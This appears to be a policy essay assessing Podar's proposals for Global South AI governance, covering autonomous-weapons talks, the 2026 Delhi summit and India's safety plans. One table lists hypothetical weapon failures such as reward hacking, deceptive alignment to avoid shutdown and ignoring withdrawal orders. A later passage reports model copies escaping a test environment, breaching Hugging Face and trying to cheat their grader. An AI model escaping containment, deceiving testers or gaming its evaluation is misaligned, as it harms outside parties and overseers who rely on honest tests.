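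The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in January 2000, is the most useful precedent because it is a binding agreement about a new technology. Before an exporter first ships a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the importing country must have the chance to study the risks and refuse, even if the science is uncertain. Developing countries had pushed for such rules against the opposition of grain exporters including the United States, Canada and Argentina. This dispute caused the first attempt to conclude the talks, in Cartagena, Colombia, to fail in 1999. The final agreement has lighter rules for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade.

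The developing countries won a real right to refuse imports, and more than 170 parties have joined, but several of the main producers, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not. An AI treaty could easily end the same way. A government can stop a shipment of seed at the border but not an online model. Its closest equivalent to refusing imports is its own purchasing, since a ministry can demand test results before it buys.

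The countries that led the Cartagena talks were also not on Podar's list. An Ethiopian scientist spoke for most of the developing countries, and a Colombian minister chaired the negotiations. This suggests that skilled negotiators and a position shared by many governments can matter more than a country's size.

Podar's candidates have weaknesses as mediators. All three belong to BRICS alongside China and Russia, which may make Washington doubt their neutrality. None of them is a leading developer of AI. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 109 notable machine learning models, including 61 from the United States, 25 from Western Europe and 15 from China. Only two came from a developing country, Egypt. A mediator doesn't need its own models and may even look more impartial without them, but it then has little to offer or withhold when a large power refuses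 to compromise.

South Africa has also struggled to settle its position. Its communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A country can mediate without a finished domestic policy, but other governments will find it harder to know what it wants.

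Malaysia, which is not on the list, has done more to build a coalition on AI safety. It proposed a safety network for ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and led the feasibility study and the consultations with other members. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* reports that the region's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025. In the same month, Podar and his co-authors were asking Northern governments to start a feasibility study on safety institutes for the South, but Malaysia had begun without waiting for them. The network's value will depend on its staff and budget once it is running.

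### Risks that differ by region

Podar argues that AI poses different problems in Lagos or Kuala Lumpur than in London or Brussels. A model trained mainly on Western data may fail in another language or society. The state may be a bigger threat than companies, and there may be no independent body able to audit a system. The EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles assume working institutions and civil liberties that some countries lack.

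This complicates his advice on consultations. If governments are copying foreign texts, more accurate copying would not be enough. Copying saves a small ministry years of drafting, and companies may already comply with the original, but a borrowed rule causes problems when it depends on an inspector or a court that does not exist. An adviser would probably need to know the local institutions, not only the EU's law, to point this out.

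### Autonomous weapons and the conflict figures

Podar's main example of a regional risk is lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that technologically advanced countries develop these weapons, but armed forces are more likely to use them in the Global Majority, where they can test new military technology with little outside scrutiny. He thinks Western policy rarely prioritizes this risk, partly because the worst consequences fall elsewhere. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

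Podar writes that over 80% of conflicts in the past decade took place in the Global South. He adds that the Global Majority accounts for over 90% of the countries listed as having extreme, high or turbulent levels of conflict by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence. Both figures are plausible, but he gives no source for the first.

Podar's figure of "over 80%" of conflicts does not establish that the Global South bears a disproportionate burden, because 88% of the world's people live there. If the share were exactly 80%, the South would have slightly fewer conflicts than its population would suggest, and the North, with 12% of the people and 20% of the conflicts, would have more. However, "over 80%" is a minimum, so the South's real share may well be above 88%.

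The ACLED figure is stronger because it counts countries, so it can fairly be compared with the South's share of countries. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, or roughly 70% of the world's states. ACLED's index places fifty countries in the three categories. If more than 90% of them are in the Global Majority, the list includes at least 46 developing countries, about a third of the total. It would then include at most four of the sixty or so other states, fewer than one in ten. By this rough measure, a developing country is about five times as likely as any other country to be on the list.

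A high level of violence does not reliably predict where autonomous weapons will appear. Mexico and Brazil rank high on ACLED's index largely because of armed criminal groups. Ukraine, in Europe, has become one of the main places where armies test drones that can find targets on their own. The countries most at risk are probably those fighting an enemy that can buy or build advanced weapons, and they are not all in the Global South.

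### Why the weapons might fail

Podar had set out the technical side earlier with Alycia Colijn of Encode's Dutch branch in *The Technical Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), a white paper responding to a draft text from a UN expert group. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be more precise than soldiers. Colijn and Podar reply that such precision requires an algorithm that sorts people and objects into categories, and that its sorting is unreliable. They list nine ways a system could fail and conclude that governments should regulate this algorithm rather than the outcomes of a weapons system.

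| Failure | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | Operators cannot tell why the system chose a target |
| Immeasurability | Testers miss behaviour that they did not know to look for |
| Degradation | Conditions change after training, for instance when an army gets new uniforms |
| No grasp of human values | A drone attacks a valuable target in a crowded market |
| Reward hacking | A system told to reduce the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks |
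| Goal misgeneralisation | A drone told to track enemy movements follows aid convoys |
| Specification gaming | A system finds a loophole in its rules and starts attacking bridges and power plants |
| Deceptive alignment | A system behaves well in tests, then reports false targets in use to avoid being shut down |
| Stop-button problem | A unit told to defend an area ignores an order to withdraw |

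These scenarios are imagined, and some are much closer to present weapons than others. Degradation is a familiar problem in machine learning. It supports Podar's regional argument because a system trained on one war may misread the clothes and vehicles of another. Deceptive alignment requires a system that can recognise a test and plan around it. A drone that only matches camera images to a list of vehicles can't do that, though one that plans its mission with a general-purpose model might. Reward hacking and specification gaming are nearly the same failure, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose.

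Colijn and Podar criticise the UN draft for placing too much trust in testing and in a human's ability to step in. They are right that a test cannot cover every battlefield, but they don't compare the machines' errors with those of soldiers, who also misidentify targets and disobey orders. If developers made the weapons more reliable than soldiers, most of this argument would no longer apply, though the moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill would remain.

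In January 2025 Podar and his co-authors went further and proposed a global moratorium. Northern military and safety experts would simulate the use of such weapons in Southern conflicts, and safety institutes would assess how their spread could destabilise particular regions. The institutes would also deploy AI tools, with help from Northern defence ministries, to detect the weapons in conflict zones. Podar and his co-authors compare this to using remote sensing to monitor treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

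The comparison is weak because a satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one with a human pilot, and a software update may turn one into the other. Inspectors would need access to the software or to records of each attack. The plan would also have Northern defence ministries watching Southern battlefields, although Podar himself says the weapons mostly come from advanced countries. Checks on developers and exporters would put more of the burden on the states that create the problem.

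### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In October 2026, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

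The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the drafting. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding text by 2028. Over the week, the supporters gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

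The conference therefore ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks but no commitment to binding rules, leaving the moratorium that Podar and his co-authors proposed no closer. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would take a more pessimistic view. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026.

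Brazil acted much as Podar hoped a middle power would, though South Africa and Indonesia were not among the seven sponsors. Southern governments took part, helped write the main proposal and had the support of most other countries. They lost because the rules gave every state a veto, and better representation would not have changed that. National law is also a weak fallback here, since a country that bans autonomous weapons at home is still exposed to an enemy that has them.

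The supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 after consensus talks produced only weak limits. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Countries that joined could still refuse to buy, host or export the weapons.

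## The Delhi summit of February 2026 as a test of the argument

Podar and his co-authors wrote their report for the Paris summit of February 2025, which already had a Southern co-chair in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, alongside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the final statement. That was about twice as many countries as at Bletchley, but the United States and the UK refused to endorse it. The British government found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, wanted the discussion to turn to AI's opportunities and thought Europe regulated too much.

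India hosted the next summit in Delhi, the first in a Global South country. About 600,000 people attended, more than 100 countries sent delegations, and 22 heads of state or government came. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, compare this attendance with about 100 people at Bletchley and just over 1,000 in Paris. Delhi's total was higher partly because it had a large exhibition and was the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation.

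### Ninety countries and no mention of safety

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers of the Delhi Declaration, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some sources give lower figures because governments kept joining. The state broadcaster's News On AIR reported a total of 88 on 21 February in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

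Forty-one of the 90 countries that endorsed the Delhi text belong to the Global South, or 44 if Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are included. Eight Global South countries were at Bletchley, and none signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Bangladesh, which had attended neither meeting, endorsed the Delhi text. Thailand, Vietnam and Pakistan have not, and only twelve of Africa's 54 countries are on the list. South Africa, one of the three countries Podar hoped would mediate between North and South, is not on it, and neither is Malaysia, which proposed South-East Asia's AI safety network.

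| Text | Countries endorsing | Mentions of AI safety | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | 14 | Yes | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Delhi Declaration has a short passage on "secure and trusted AI" in place of one on safety. In it, governments recognise the importance of security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures", but they name no severe risk of the kind ministers described at Seoul. Singh and colleagues count ten uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration and no mention of human rights, which Podar and his co-authors made one of their five objectives.

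### The dispute over diluted safety

Some people in the field had expected this. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer before the summit that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley", since the organisers had set up seven working groups on everything from energy to job training. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme and helped to organise the summit, described three goals:

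- using AI to empower people and promote innovation
- presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world
- widening access to computing power, data and algorithms

He said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years.

The results largely followed his list. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment in AI. Thirteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, also signed voluntary commitments to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages. At Seoul, companies had promised to hold back a model whose risks crossed a threshold. The Delhi commitments are useful to a labour ministry, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe.

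Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative had proposed, with co-authors, splitting the work into two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries and companies would handle the safety of advanced AI, and a much broader group would discuss how AI can serve the public. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. She is surely right that no government will share the details of a dangerous capability with ninety others.

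The history of the summits gives less support to the idea that Southern members pushed safety out. The Bletchley Declaration had eight Southern signatories and the most mentions of safety. The largest drop in mentions came between Seoul and Paris, when the host was European and Washington had a new administration. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. India chose a development agenda for Delhi, so it has some responsibility for what followed. But the American delegation there strongly opposed any mechanism for global AI governance and would probably have refused a text with firm safety commitments. The same government would sit in Velasco's core group, and leaving out Kenya or Brazil would not make it more willing to accept such commitments.

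The core group might also be smaller than its supporters expect. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the Delhi summit that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. By that standard, most of Europe would be on the outer track with Africa.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, led the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He rejects the charge that the summit diluted safety. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he estimates that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. The estimate is weak evidence of attention to safety, because it includes events on access, which critics say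 took safety's place. Some sessions addressed frontier risk. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a government blog, describes one at which ministers and safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape safety standards together.

Ravindran argues more convincingly that it would be a mistake to open the conversation in the Global South with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk", when AI could improve basic health care, schooling and government services for a great many people there. The number is a caricature, since a large survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of about 5%. But Podar gave much the same advice when he told safety advocates to start with harms that officials already recognise. At the Delhi summit, governments started with the benefits and never reached the severe risks, which shows the weakness of that advice.

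Ravindran's group produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It sets out the issues a national policy should address and leaves the answers to each government. Ravindran said almost none of the 22 would have supported a prescriptive text. Podar had complained in his early notes about this kind of open-ended agreement. The group's other product, the Trusted AI Commons, is meant to be a shared library of tests, data sets and good practice for places with little money or data. In June 2026 it had not yet opened, and it lacked the budget to develop anything of its own.

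The Delhi summit may have given less attention to safety, but it did not clearly give more to the social harms that worry Podar. Alanoca and Okolo argue that the summit continued the move towards innovation and national AI champions that began in Paris, even though a Global Majority country hosted it. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, pointed out that organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which had the last slot on the last day in a distant room. The summit's dates also clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. GPD, a group that works on human rights and technology, expressed similar doubts in *The AI Governance Void* (2026), describing its unease at the host's closeness to companies whose investment India wanted.

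This criticism matters for Podar's case because he tends to treat Southern governments as representing Southern concerns. Governments also want to promote industries and attract investors, and the people most exposed to a faulty welfare system may want something quite different from their ministry.

Events since the summit have weakened Abhishek Singh's claim that the worst has not happened. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) describes an incident that summer in which copies of an unreleased model at a leading AI company escaped their test environment. Some 700 copies worked together and took about five days to break into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research. They were trying to learn how their automated grader worked so they could cheat it. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

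Nobody died in the incident, and it was far from an existential catastrophe, but the victim was an outside company whose services researchers everywhere use. The countries on Velasco's outer track therefore have a direct interest in how the core group tests its models. Ravindran and Joshi concluded that India needs independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory reporting of incidents. Three months earlier, Ravindran had called "existential risk" one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. The two views are compatible, but his proposals now go well beyond the voluntary measures in the Delhi text.

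### The Global South network

Of the launches at Delhi, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI came closest to Podar's hopes. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many Southern countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks civil society groups can fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can notice failures that laboratory tests would miss.

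Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters break and who may need urgent care. In some local languages, the phrase for waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency, and a test written in English and then translated would probably not reveal the problem.

The network announced five projects for its first year. Three are the language tests, purchasing guidelines and health evaluation described earlier. The fourth is a classification of AI harms related to gender, as a step towards a database of incidents, and the fifth is work with ITS Rio on evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs. Microsoft offered infrastructure and data, which could help a small network a great deal but would make it partly dependent on a company whose products it may need to criticise.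 Ravindran was still cautious in June, saying "We will see how it shapes up."

Podar envisioned a more official effort, led by the governments of Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. Groups from Brazil and South Africa helped found the network, but they do not represent their governments and cannot sign or block an agreement. Ravindran says the Indian government approves of the network, but no state backs it. The network will have to gain influence through evidence, and the purchasing guidelines may be the best way to do so.

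Ravindran's working group was closer to the mediation Podar imagined, because it brought Brazil together with Japan, a rich AI power. Ravindran was surprised that the co-chairs never disagreed about the focus of their work. All three wanted to avoid regulation that would hold back the use of AI. Their agreement makes the group a poor test of whether Brazil could mediate a dispute.

### What became of the January 2025 recommendations

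Podar and his co-authors put safety institutes first. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, four days after Podar posted the report. The report is very unlikely to have caused this, because Indian policy circles had been discussing an institute since at least August 2024.

It is unclear how far India has got in setting up an AI safety institute. On 15 February 2026 the government's press office, PIB, published *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary of national guidelines that still recommend establishing one. In September, Ravindran and Joshi wrote that the country lacked experts whose job is to "independently measure, monitor and inspect". In October, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the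 developing world. Podar's report had made the same argument about the Global South as a whole.

India also has no dedicated AI law that would let an institute demand a model from its developer or stop a release. The government has moved slowly towards one:

- In July 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, promised "a well-calibrated set of rules", as reported in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).
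- By September the government was saying that India might need a law. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argued that it should bind the state as strictly as business, which would answer Podar's worry about ministries and police forces.
- On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).
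- On 6 December the paper was late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) gives the ministry's reason in its headline.

India's cybersecurity agency has obtained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, and is using it in an isolated environment to look for software vulnerabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. This goes further than Podar and colleagues' January 2025 report. They asked only that Northern institutes share their evaluations before deployment. Ravindran had suggested in June that India use its large market as leverage to get access to frontier models. Whether or not India did so here, Lesotho's market is too small for it to try the same thing.

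Other Southern countries have made little progress on safety institutes. Thigo said at the summit that Kenya was still the only Southern member of the international network. The Delhi Declaration contains no plan for new safety institutes, although governments took note of a network of scientific institutions.

Testing across languages and cultures has moved furthest. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies agreed in the second of their Delhi commitments to work with governments and others on data sets and tests for under-represented languages, but kept the freedom to choose the methods. Podar and his co-authors had asked for something similar, but so had others, and the ministers at Seoul had accepted the principle eight months before Podar's group published its report. The companies' freedom over methods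 seriously limits the commitment, because a company that picks both the languages and the test can usually find a combination on which its model does well.

The proposals on development projects have a loose counterpart in the Global AI Impact Commons, another product of the summit. It is a library of successful AI projects that records the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courts that African courts are now trying out. Singh and colleagues suggest adding projects that failed, which would bring the library closer to the audits Podar and his co-authors wanted.

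The Delhi Declaration does not include their idea of consulting absent governments after each summit. India tried to reduce the number of absent governments by inviting more countries, but this does nothing for the hundred or so that did not endorse the text. The UN is now the more obvious place for those countries to be heard.

### The UN and the Swiss summit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. Ravindran joined it after the Delhi summit. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state that was first held in Geneva in July 2026.

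India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the meeting that the UN was the right place to build consensus and that developing countries needed more support to take part. According to ANI's report of the speech, *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), he also called for human oversight and respect for human rights. India therefore pressed a concern in Geneva that is missing from the declaration it negotiated in Delhi five months earlier.

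PNAI (2026), an AI policy network within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, had proposed a demanding test for the Dialogue, which was whether developing countries would shape the priorities, contribute to decisions and get the money and training to carry them out. Komaitis (2026), in *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?*, thought the Dialogue would determine whether Delhi's principles become enforceable global standards. That was more than one meeting could do, because the General Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to bind anyone and the United States opposes global governance of AI. Governments from the Global South can speak there without an invitation, but AI developers don't have to act on what they say.

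Podar does not appear to have published an assessment of Delhi or of the UN meeting.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Ravindran wants it to keep the focus on the Global South and give more resources to the projects begun in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society groups to help design the agenda, and they warn that visas and prices in one of the world's most expensive cities will keep people away unless the organisers help them. The Geneva summit could easily be less inclusive than Delhi's, even if more governments sign its text.

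Tejas Bharadwaj, one of the Carnegie authors, makes the most ambitious suggestion for Geneva. He proposes that governments discuss an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently and in the contexts where people use them. Sharing the cost would help countries that cannot afford their own institute, but the institution would still need the leading companies, or the governments that regulate them, to hand over the models.
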